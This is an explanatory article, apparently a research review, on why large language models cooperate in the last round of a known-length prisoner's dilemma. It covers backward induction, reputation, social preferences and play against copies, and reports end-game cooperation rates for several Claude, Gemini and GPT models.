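# Why language models cooperate in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma

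## The game, the prediction and three explanations for cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. The name comes from a story about two arrested suspects, each of whom can go free by confessing while the other stays silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it one hundred times. The colleagues did not defect in every round, which the mathematician John Nash attributed partly to the difficulty of reasoning backward through a hundred moves.

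Researchers now have large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same game. They describe the payoffs in a prompt, ask for a choice, report the partner's choice and ask again. When the prompt states the number of rounds, standard game theory predicts that self-interested players defect in every round. Some models do this, some defect only in the last round, and some keep cooperating even then, when the partner can no longer reward or punish them.

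### The last round

The payoffs used throughout are these, with the row player's points first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models with these payoffs, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, used the same payoffs while examining the internal activity of smaller models. Cooperating every time gives each player 3 a round, more than the average of 2.5 they would get by taking turns exploiting each other, so the players have no better joint plan.

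In a single round, a player whose partner cooperates gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore the dominant action, meaning that it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the partner does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reach this conclusion, not what the partner will do or whether the partner is rational.

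### Ten rounds, solved backward

Now the two players play ten rounds. Both know there are ten and can see all earlier moves. Round 10 is the last, so the players face the single-round game, whatever happened before. Both defect and get 1 point each.

In round 9, a player who has worked this out expects 1 point from round 10 no matter what happens now. Over rounds 9 and 10, defecting against a cooperator yields 5 + 1 = 6 points and cooperating yields 3 + 1 = 4. Against a defector, the totals are 2 and 1. Both players therefore defect in round 9 as well. In round 8, each player expects 2 points from rounds 9 and 10 whatever happens, so defecting again scores higher. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. The players finish with 10 points each, but would have had 30 each if both had cooperated throughout.

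This method is called backward induction. It solves a game from the last move to the first, assuming that each later move will be the mover's best. The spread of defection from the last round to earlier ones is called unravelling. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives a short general proof for a related game in which a donor can give up *c* of their own payoff to benefit someone else. In the last period, donating yields −*c* and refusing yields 0, so the donor refuses. In any earlier period, the donor must also consider future payoffs. But if everyone will refuse from the next period on, those payoffs are the same whether or not the donor gives, so the donor again compares −*c* with 0 and refuses.

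Backward induction finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. The better-known Nash equilibrium is weaker. It requires only that no player could gain by switching strategy, given how the game unfolds, so it allows plans for unreached rounds that would be foolish if those rounds came up. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a known end, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round.

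The argument for defecting in round 10 rests only on dominance, while the argument for defecting earlier also depends on beliefs about the partner. In round 9, a player must believe that the partner will defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9. In round 8, the player also needs a belief about what the partner believes, and by round 1 the argument requires nine levels of belief. Philosophers have long disputed whether players who have been cooperating would still hold these beliefs, a doubt that *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) sets out to answer. A little uncertainty about the partner can also make early cooperation sensible.

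A model can therefore fail at either step separately. If it cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, it has taken the dominance step but has either not done the induction or not trusted the partner to do it. This may not be a failure, since against a partner who always cooperates it earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating in every round and 10 at equilibrium. A model that cooperates in round 10 gives up 2 points if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner defects, so it loses points whatever it believes about the partner. Either it has not made the comparison, or it is not trying to maximise its own points. This makes final-round cooperation much better evidence about motives than a cooperation rate averaged over the whole game.

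Correct play is also weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems, because textbooks often state the answer to the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model that has only memorized "defect when the game is finite" will defect in all ten rounds without working through either step.

### Two related games

Some of the evidence comes from the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or taking the larger share, which ends the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which players take one or two bills per turn from a stack of one-dollar bills until someone takes two or the stack runs out. With five bills, if both players always take one, the first ends up with three dollars and the second with two. But the second player, facing the last two bills, does better to take both. Foreseeing that, the first player does better to take two on the turn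 before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so the first player takes two dollars on the opening move and the other three go unclaimed. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) gave models two versions with six decisions each, one ending in an equal division and one whose ending encourages players to get out first. In both, backward induction leads to taking at the first opportunity. Nearly every choice in a centipede game tests backward induction and very few test dominance alone, so passing early is different evidence from cooperating in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma.

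The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses a version taken from an experiment with people. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so a player loses 0.6 on balance by contributing a token, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything gets 44. Contributing nothing is the dominant action in the last round, and the same unravelling argument applies to earlier rounds. Because players choose how much to contribute, the game can also show partial cooperation.

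### Known and unknown horizons

The unravelling argument starts from a round in which dominance alone is enough to justify defection. If the players do not know which round is last, there may be no such round, and the prediction of constant defection no longer follows.

Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability *p*, and that both players follow a simple rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good. Cooperating forever earns 3 / (1 − *p*) points on average. Defecting now earns 5 points and then 1 point in each later round, for an average total of 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, told models in their repeated games that there was a 99% chance of another round. With the payoffs above, cooperation would earn 300 points on average and defection 104. Constant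 defection is still an equilibrium in such a game, but there are many others, and a self-interested player can cooperate without making a mistake.

The prediction no longer follows when there is no commonly known upper limit on the number of rounds. Uncertainty about the length is not enough by itself. If both players know that the game cannot go beyond, say, round 50, and each knows that the other knows it, they would defect in round 50 if they got there, and the same backward reasoning applies to every earlier round.

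Researchers have missed this distinction. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its first version, which had compared models' cooperation with the prediction for games of known length. Every game ran for fifteen rounds, but the prompt showed only the current round number, not the total. The models cooperated at high rates through round 15, which does not contradict the theory because they could not know that round was the last.

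Final-round cooperation is relevant here only when the experiment tells the model which round is last. Affonso's prompts state the total number of rounds. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compares sessions of known, fixed length with sessions that a die may end after any round, for both people and models. A separate test by Liu and colleagues is probably the cleanest. They gave a model the same record of past play and the same payoffs, and varied only the instructions about the future. In one version the current round was the last, while in the other there was a 99% chance of another round and the goal was to maximise long-run points.

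### How a language model becomes an assistant

Two of the three explanations each attribute the cooperation to a particular stage of a model's training. In the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text, most of it written by people, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any kind of text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, as if continuing a list.

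Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they train the model on example prompts paired with good answers so that it gives similar answers. The result is called an SFT model. They then train this model on preferences or rewards. A person, another model or an automatic check scores or compares the model's answers, and the training makes the better-rated kind more likely. In one widely used form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate model learns to predict people's ratings and supplies the reward. Developers can reward fairness and consideration at this stage, but they can also reward correct solutions to mathematics problems, and these two kinds of reward might push play in a prisoner's dilemma in opposite directions.

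Many companies release only the finished assistant, so comparing training stages requires model families whose developers have also published the intermediate versions. Liu and colleagues assembled seven such families, each with a base model, an SFT model and a version trained further on preferences or rewards.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that training gives models a prosocial disposition, meaning a stable tendency to give weight to others' payoffs or to norms of fairness, even when this lowers their own payoff. On this view, a model that cooperates in round 10 has made no error. It considers more than the points in the prompt, so the matrix above does not describe the game it is playing. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos note that earlier work credited GPT-4's cooperation to RLHF. Affonso takes the final-round cooperation of some Claude models as a sign that they treat cooperation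 as a "terminal value", something pursued for its own sake, but adds that the experiment cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that these models are not inclined to apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

That plainer reading belongs to the second explanation, failed reasoning, of which Teo gives the most specific version. In Teo's account, a model recognises the type of game, retrieves a level of cooperation that its training has tied to that type, and keeps to it from round to round. It may cooperate more in a game of indefinite length than in a finite one, but it does not work out what being in the last round implies. Teo therefore expected no defection even in a round that the prompt explicitly marked as final. Defecting there requires only recognising that defection is the dominant choice, so the proposed failure is more basic than being unable to carry out a ten-step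 backward induction.

The third explanation is that models imitate human data. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, argue that a model trained to predict text has learned to describe cooperation without ever having had anything to gain or lose by it. It cooperates because the text it learned from presents cooperation as the right thing to do. A model that imitates how people play should cooperate less in the last round, as people do, but one that imitates what people write and recommend could cooperate more steadily than people ever have. Downes and colleagues lean towards the second possibility.

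The table shows what to expect if each explanation is correct. Several entries are inferred from the explanations and are not predictions their proponents have published.

| What changes | Prosocial disposition | Failed reasoning | Imitation of human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The prompt announces the last round | Cooperation continues, since it never depended on the future | No change if the model misses dominance; defection in the last round only if it misses just the induction | A partial drop if the model copies human play; little change if it copies what people recommend |
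| (b) The model reasons longer | Cooperation survives, and the reasoning notes the gain from defecting and sets it aside | Cooperation falls, first in the last round and then earlier | Play moves towards whatever the stated payoffs reward, here defection |
| (c) Base and post-trained versions play the same game | The post-trained version cooperates more | No firm prediction; less cooperation if post-training improved the reasoning | The base model already cooperates, perhaps more than its successors |
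| (d) Neutral labels replace "cooperate" and "defect" | Little change, since the payoffs still show who gains and who loses | Little change if the model miscalculates; a drop if it relied on recognising the game | Cooperation falls, since the words that called up the pattern are gone |
| (e) The partner defects | Continued cooperation from an altruist; withdrawal from a model that follows a norm of fairness | A fixed reaction, or none, that ignores how many rounds remain | Retaliation of the kind people show or describe |

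Row (c) separates the explanations most clearly, and Downes and colleagues treat it as a test. If alignment training is the source of the cooperation, base models should defect more, whereas on their own account base models should cooperate more. Row (b) separates a prosocial disposition from the other two explanations but does not separate those two from each other. For example, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, cooperate less in public goods games than traditional models do, and this result is consistent with both failed reasoning and imitation. The imitation account also implies that more reasoning should raise cooperation in a game whose stated payoffs reward it, and Downes and colleagues accept that the opposite result would count against their account.

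Row (e) is the weakest, because "prosocial" covers motives that lead to different choices once a partner defects. Consider a player who values each of the partner's points at a fraction *w* of its own. Against a cooperator, it cooperates if 3 + 3*w* exceeds 5, which requires *w* above two thirds. Against a defector, it cooperates if 5*w* exceeds 1 + *w*, which requires only *w* above one quarter. A plain altruist should therefore be more willing to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, whereas a conditional cooperator cooperates after the partner cooperates and defects after the partner defects. A model that retaliates may still have a prosocial disposition, but that disposition can't consist simply of caring about the other player's score.

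The explanations can also be true together, because imitation and post-training explain where a tendency to cooperate came from, while failed reasoning explains what happens when the model chooses. Human text might supply a habit of cooperating, post-training might strengthen or restrain it, and the habit might decide the last round only when the model never compares the payoffs. Teo's hypotheses combine two of these elements, since Teo expects instruction training to raise the level at which a model starts to contribute. Different models may also cooperate for different reasons, and so may one model under different prompts. The explanations conflict outright only about origins, since a model's post-training cannot have created a tendency to cooperate that its base model already showed in full.

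## When cooperating near a known end can be rational

Theorists have defended cooperation in games with a known end on several grounds. Cooperating can build a reputation, the premises of backward induction may be too strong, the player may care how the partner does, and the partner may be likely to make the same choice. Reputation and doubts about backward induction can justify cooperating for most of the game, but not in the last round. Caring about the partner and expecting the partner to choose the same way don't depend on future rounds, so if they justify cooperating at all, they justify it in the last round too.

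### Building a reputation

In many experiments, people cooperate for a while and earn more than the equilibrium predicts. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, tried to explain this while still assuming that players are self-interested. They changed one assumption by having one player believe there is a small chance that the partner can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

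A case with two rounds left shows why this matters. Suppose the player cooperated in round 8, and the partner plays tit-for-tat with probability *d* and otherwise defects in both remaining rounds. The player has four plans:

| Plan for rounds 9 and 10 | Points if partner plays tit-for-tat | Points if partner defects twice | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 7*d* + 1 |
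| Defect twice | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4*d* + 2 |
| Cooperate twice | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 6*d* |
| Defect, then cooperate | 5 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 4*d* + 1 |

Cooperating now and defecting in the last round is the best plan if *d* exceeds 1/3. In a longer game a much smaller chance is enough, because a tit-for-tat partner has more rounds in which to return cooperation. Suppose all ten rounds remain and the partner either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. A player who cooperates first, copies the partner through round 9 and then defects scores 32 points against tit-for-tat and 9 against the defector. A player who always defects scores 14 and 10. Cooperating first therefore has the higher expected score if *d* exceeds 1/19, or about 5%.

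Kreps and colleagues deal with a harder case, in which a partner who isn't bound to tit-for-tat is also rational and knows that the player is unsure which kind of partner it faces. If this rational partner ever defects when tit-for-tat would have cooperated, its rationality becomes common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. The usual unravelling follows, and both defect for the rest of the game. With many rounds left, the rational partner therefore does better to play exactly as tit-for-tat would. The player gains by cooperating too, even while suspecting that the partner is only imitating tit-for-tat.

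Kreps and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects. The limit depends on the payoffs and the initial probability of tit-for-tat but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate in nearly every round. With the payoffs used here, the proof guarantees that the rational partner imitates tit-for-tat whenever more than 6/*q* + 2 rounds remain, where *q* is the probability that the other player currently assigns to tit-for-tat. If *q* is 10%, more than 62 rounds must remain, so the guarantee doesn't cover a ten-round game. But Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose, and cooperation can last much closer to the end.

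In one variation, cooperation can be rational even though the player knows that the partner is not bound to tit-for-tat, because the partner is not sure that the player knows. The partner keeps playing as if bound to it, hoping to deceive the player, and the player pretends to be deceived because this gives a higher payoff than revealing what the player knows.

A player has no reputation left to protect in round 10. In the table above, cooperating twice always earns *d* + 1 points less than cooperating once and then defecting. Only the player who can play nothing but tit-for-tat cooperates in the last round of this model. A language model that defects only in the last round, as some do, therefore behaves like a self-interested player with a reputation to protect. One that also cooperates in the last round behaves like the tit-for-tat player whom the self-interested player imitates.

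### What to believe after an unexpected move

The reputation model assumes that a player has doubts about the partner from the start. Other critics of backward induction argue that such doubts can arise during play even if neither player began with them. Pettit and Sugden (*The Backward Induction Paradox*, 1989) found constant defection an implausible solution to the repeated dilemma. In Asheim and Brunnschweiler's summary of the argument (*Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, 2022), a player might cooperate to signal that they are willing to keep cooperating, and both players might then play tit-for-tat for a while.

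A player choosing in round 1 has to consider how the partner would respond to cooperation. The theory rules out cooperation between players who know each other to be rational, so a partner who sees it must revise some belief.

Sugden (1991) works through this problem in a short centipede game. Player A can stop at once, leaving both with nothing, or pay £1 so that B receives £10. If A pays, B can stop or pay £1 so that A receives £10. If B pays, A can stop, leaving both with £9, or pay another £1 so that B receives a further £10. A would stop at this last move, since £9 is better than £8. B, expecting this, would stop one move earlier to get £10 instead of £9. A, expecting that, stops immediately rather than lose £1.

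If A continues anyway, B might conclude that A is irrational, or that A thinks B is. If B thinks there is more than a 10% chance that A will also pay at the last move, B does better to continue. If A foresees this, A should continue at the first move, since A can then stop at the last move with £9. The standard conclusion holds only if B would put the chance at 10% or lower. Sugden objects that this condition is a claim about how irrational people behave, and that it can't be justified by assumptions about rational players.

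The game theorist Robert Aumann defended the standard conclusion. *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) proves that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Much of the criticism concerned the theorem's assumption that players would choose rationally even at points they know play will never reach.

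*On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) shows that a weaker assumption is enough for the centipede game. It need only be common knowledge at the start that players will choose rationally at the points play actually reaches. The proof starts from the latest point that play could reach under this assumption. If that point comes after the opening move, the player who moved just before it knew that the game would end there. That player could have earned more by ending the game a turn earlier, so continuing was irrational at a point that play reached. This contradicts the assumption, so the first player must end the game on the opening move. The proof doesn't depend on what players would do after an irrational move.

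The game theorist Ken Binmore was not persuaded by the formal arguments on either side. In *Rationality and backward induction* (1997), he argues that what would follow a deviation depends on details of context that the formal models leave out. He also argues that rational players would not necessarily return to their backward induction strategies after someone had departed from them. His later paper, *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), accepts that a suitable reinterpretation of "knowledge" can justify Aumann's claim. Halpern's *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (2016) similarly reconciles apparently opposite results proved by Aumann and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. The two interpret "if the player were to reach this point" differently, and Halpern gives a model in which both results are true.

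Aumann's theorem is hard to fault on what follows from common knowledge of rationality. Its critics are more persuasive when they doubt that players would keep the necessary beliefs after seeing evidence against them. This doubt matters more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma than in a centipede game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the repeated dilemma is not a game of perfect information, because the players move simultaneously within each round. Rabinowicz, in *Grappling With the Centipede*, defends backward induction for games in which the move it recommends ends the game, but defecting doesn't end a repeated dilemma.

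Players in the repeated dilemma also meet again, so a player's surprising move is evidence about their later ones. Asheim and Brunnschweiler isolate this effect with a three-move centipede game. When the same person makes the first and last moves, a partner who sees an unexpected first move can reasonably expect another surprise at the end. A one-third chance of that second surprise is enough to make continuing worthwhile. If a different person with identical payoffs makes the last move, the partner learns nothing about it from the first, and backward induction holds.

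In *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Lindgren and Verendel (2013) simulated populations in which some strategies exploit this kind of evidence. "Convincers" cooperate in the first two rounds whatever happens, while "followers" defect at first but respond to an invitation to cooperate. More successful strategies spread, and random mutation keeps reintroducing the others. For many payoffs, the population never settled on constant defection and instead cycled between mixtures of strategies, even when mutation was very rare. When convincers and followers were excluded and mutation was rare enough, the population stayed close to constant defection.

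Players may also be unsure what their partner knows about the length of the game. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible in equilibrium. An experimenter can easily create such a departure by accident, by telling a model that there are ten rounds but not that its partner has been told the same.

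So a model that cooperates in round 3 of a ten-round game may be reasoning well. But these doubts are all about what the partner will do later, so they give no reason to cooperate in round 10, the last round. Sugden's player A earns more by stopping at the last move, however B has behaved. Asheim and Brunnschweiler's procedure repeatedly discards strategies that no reasonable belief would support, and it discards the plan to continue at the last move in the first step. Lindgren and Verendel also note that a strategy willing to cooperate through the final round does worse than one that stops cooperating a round earlier.

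### Giving weight to the partner's points

A player that cares about its partner's score can have a reason to cooperate in round 10 that doesn't depend on beliefs about the future. If it values each of its partner's points at a fraction *w* of one of its own, it will cooperate when *w* is above 2/3 and it knows the partner will cooperate, or when *w* is above 1/4 and it knows the partner will defect.

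The players choose simultaneously, so a player's better choice depends on how likely they think the partner is to cooperate. If that probability is *q*, cooperating is worth *q*(3 + 3*w*) + (1 − *q*)5*w*, and defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 + *w*). Cooperating is better when *w* exceeds (1 + *q*) / (4 − *q*). If the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43.

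When *w* is above 2/3, the player prefers to cooperate whatever the partner does, so cooperation is the dominant action. If both players have such weights and this is common knowledge, players who reason exactly as game theory assumes will cooperate in all ten rounds, because the weights change their payoffs. The argument is backward induction. Both cooperate in round 10 whatever happened before, so their choices in round 9 can't affect round 10, and they cooperate in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies back to round 1.

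Two thirds is a large weight to put on a stranger's points. A player whose weight is between 1/4 and 2/3 prefers to do the opposite of whatever the partner does, so something else must explain a model that cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors.

One possible reason to cooperate is that a player may "enjoy" cooperation when the partner cooperates too, as in a second model by Kreps and colleagues. If the player values mutual cooperation at 3 + *e* points, instead of the 3 in the table, it prefers to cooperate with a cooperator when *e* is above 2, but still prefers to defect against a defector. When *e* is 3, cooperating is the better choice if the partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate.

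If both players have this motive, the last round becomes a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the stag hunt to a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, but can each leave to catch a hare alone. In this game, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Cooperating in round 10 is rational for each player if each expects the other to cooperate, but the payoffs don't guarantee that they will expect this. Kreps and colleagues call this kind of cooperation "boot-strapping".

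In the same model, reputation can sustain cooperation between two entirely selfish players. If each sees even a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds. The uncertainty has to exist on both sides, because when only one player's payoffs are in doubt, constant defection is the only equilibrium.

### Playing against a copy

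A language model can play against an exact copy of itself, which people almost never do. An experimenter can run the same model twice with the same prompt and let the copies play each other. Philosophers had already considered this case as a thought experiment. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the partner is a perfect replica who is bound to do whatever the player does, so only two outcomes seem possible. The player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, and so should cooperate.

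The likeness need not be perfect. Suppose the partner chooses the same action as the player with probability *p*, whichever action that is. A player who cooperates expects 3*p* points, and one who defects expects *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Cooperation has the higher expected score when *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. This is evidential reasoning, because the player treats its own choice as evidence about what the partner will do.

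The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a stronger version, which he called "superrationality". He argued that if a symmetrical problem has a rational answer, all rational thinkers will find it. Each should therefore choose the action that is best if everyone chooses it, which in the prisoner's dilemma is cooperation. The players don't need to be copies of each other or estimate *p*, because their shared rationality is supposed to make their choices match.

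Causal decision theorists reject both versions because the player's choice has no effect on the partner's. *Causal decision theory* (Joyce, 2016) presents the standard argument that the player does better by defecting, whatever the twin does. If the partner cooperates with some probability *q* that the player can't change, cooperating yields an average of 3*q* points and defecting yields 4*q* + 1, so defecting gains *q* + 1 points even against a perfect copy. Two copies that reason this way end up with 1 point each instead of 3, but neither could have done better by changing its own choice alone.

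The same disagreement divides philosophers over Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Taking both boxes always adds a thousand dollars, yet people who take one box usually leave with a million. The philosopher David Lewis argued that a prisoner's dilemma between similar players has the same structure. Evidential reasoning favours taking one box once the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. This threshold is much lower than 5/7 because the extra thousand dollars is so small compared with the million. According to the encyclopedia, each view still has committed supporters, so a model that cooperates with its copy for evidential reasons is taking one side of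 an open dispute.

On the evidential view, the argument for cooperating applies only if the player's own choice changes what it should expect from the partner. Copies can match most of the time without meeting this condition. Suppose a model knows that it cooperates in 90% of runs and that each run is sampled independently. Two copies will make the same choice 82% of the time, well above 5/7. But the partner cooperates with probability 90% whichever choice the player makes, so the player's choice provides no further evidence and defecting still yields more points. The argument also requires the model to know, or at least suspect, that the partner is a copy.

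Players who can inspect each other have a less disputed reason to cooperate. The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote programs that could read and run one another before moving. Roughly, one of them cooperated if the other program would cooperate in return, and defected otherwise. It cooperated with a copy of itself and defected against a program that always defected. In this setting, a program's cooperative design can cause the other program to cooperate, so even a causal decision theorist could recommend building such a program. But a model that is given only the payoffs and the earlier moves can't inspect the other player in this way.

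### Points in a prompt and what a player values

In game theory, a payoff is supposed to include everything about an outcome that matters to the player. The points in a prompt are numbers chosen by an experimenter, and a model may value something else. Sugden describes a view, going back to David Hume, that reason serves the passions and that no feeling is reasonable or unreasonable in itself. On that view, caring about a partner's points is no more irrational than caring about one's own. Departing from the equilibrium calculated from the points is therefore not irrational by itself. Szabó and Fáth similarly conclude in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that when people cooperate in a finitely repeated dilemma, either the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model of their situation or they don't meet the theory's assumptions.

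If this defence lets a theorist add any value that makes a choice look sensible, no choice will ever count as a mistake. Expected utility theory sets some limits. Sugden explains that, in the standard version, the description of an outcome may not refer to the options the person turned down. A theorist may therefore include the partner's score in the outcome, but not the satisfaction of having resisted a temptation, because that satisfaction depends on an option the person turned down.

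The idea that a model puts a fixed weight on its partner's points can also be tested. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator falls from 5 to 4 and the other payoffs stay the same, a model that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 1 point and gives its partner 3, so the weight needed to justify cooperating drops from 2/3 to 1/3. A model that cooperates with cooperators when the reward is 5 should therefore also do so when it is 4. If no consistent weight, enjoyment of mutual cooperation or expectation about the partner fits the model's choices, a mistake becomes the more likely explanation.

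If a prompt tells a model to maximise its own points and the model adopts that goal, concern for the partner no longer justifies cooperating in round 10. Cooperation could then be justified only if the model treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will do. When researchers code a model's stated reasons for cooperating in round 10, fear of retaliation in round 11 is an error because the game has ended by then, but the view that exploitation is unfair is not.

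## What models do when they are told which round is last

Affonso ran the broadest experiment on this question, with 25 models from seven developers playing 38 games. Each prompt described the payoffs in words, listed all earlier moves, gave the current round number and the total number of rounds, and asked for a choice. Neutral letters, such as J and F, replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect". Akata, Schulz and colleagues had already used this format in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, where models played against each other, simple strategies and people.

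Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Affonso ran each combination five times. The other nine, which cost 10 to 30 times as much per match, were the developers' leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These nine played only the fixed strategies, once in each combination.

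### Three end-game patterns

The table gives the percentage of matches in which some of the models cooperated in a given round. It pools the prisoner's dilemma with other games in which individual and shared interests conflict.

| Model | Matches | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
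| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100 | 75.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5 | 41.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso identifies three patterns. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperate in more than half of their matches in round 10, compared with the 10 to 20% that Affonso cites for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperates in more than half of its matches in every round through round 9, and in none in round 10. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperates.

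Several models fit none of the three patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperates about half as often in round 10 as in round 9, although the next version, Sonnet 4.6, shows no change. With 87 and 90 matches, chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so not all of Anthropic's leading models sustain cooperation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro abandon cooperation as completely as Gemini 3 Pro does, and Affonso's definition of that pattern excludes them only because it requires a cooperation rate above 50% in round 9. GPT-4o Mini gradually cooperates less over the ten rounds, and DeepSeek R1 stays at about the same middling rate throughout.

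The sharp drops are easier to interpret than the sustained cooperation. A model whose cooperation rate falls from 54% to zero between rounds 9 and 10 is responding to the announced end, since nothing else changes so abruptly then. Teo's prediction that models would not defect even in a round marked as final therefore fails for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1. Both cooperate in earlier rounds, as a self-interested player with a reputation to protect would, and then defect in the last round, where defection is the dominant choice.

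### What a rate of 57% means

Affonso takes the Claude models' final-round cooperation as a sign that they value cooperation for its own sake. We can't judge that interpretation without knowing what the 57% figure measures.

Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 56.9% equals 41 out of 72, and Affonso's supplement lists 72 matches for that model. The numbers listed for all 25 models also add up to the 7,668 matches in the end-game analysis. Another passage in the supplement puts the number of matches as low as seven for a leading model, but seven matches could only produce rates that are multiples of about 14%. Seven may be a count per game. Even with 72 matches, sampling error leaves a range of roughly 45% to 68%.

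The mixture of games is a bigger problem, because cooperating in the final round requires a much smaller sacrifice in some than in others. Affonso used four prisoner's dilemmas, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points but exploiting a cooperator gives 4, 5, 6 or 7. A player who cooperates with a cooperator therefore gives up 1, 2, 3 or 4 points so that the partner gets 3 more. This is worthwhile only if the player values each of the partner's points at more than 1/3, 2/3, 1 or 4/3 of its own. In the last game, defecting raises the two players' combined score from 6 to 7, so even a player who cared equally about both scores would defect.

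The public goods games vary even more. In the most generous version, a player who contributes a token loses 0.2 and gives the three others 2.4 between them, so a weight of 1/12 is enough. In the least generous version, the player loses 0.7 and gives them 0.9, so the weight must be at least 7/9. There is also a commons dilemma, in which players harvest from a shared stock and get nothing if they take more than 70 units in total. If one player takes 35, a selfish partner does best to take 35 too. Restraint in the last round can therefore be selfish, and backward induction does not predict that it will disappear.

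Suppose a model values others' points half as much as its own, and its partners cooperate. In the last round it would cooperate in the mildest prisoner's dilemma and contribute in two of the three public goods games, but defect in the other three dilemmas. Its cooperation rate across all the games would then be intermediate, even though its values never changed. Separate final-round rates for each game would show whether a single weight on others' points could explain a model's choices. Affonso's paper does not give these rates, but it should be possible to calculate them from the published round-by-round data.

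The partners also matter. Affonso lists 13 fixed strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Eight of them keep cooperating with a player who never defects, assuming that strategies open with cooperation when their description doesn't specify a first move. They include tit-for-tat, a more forgiving version of it, and a strategy that always cooperates. Of the other five, one always defects, one chooses at random, one starts by defecting and then copies the player, and two do the opposite of whatever the player did last.

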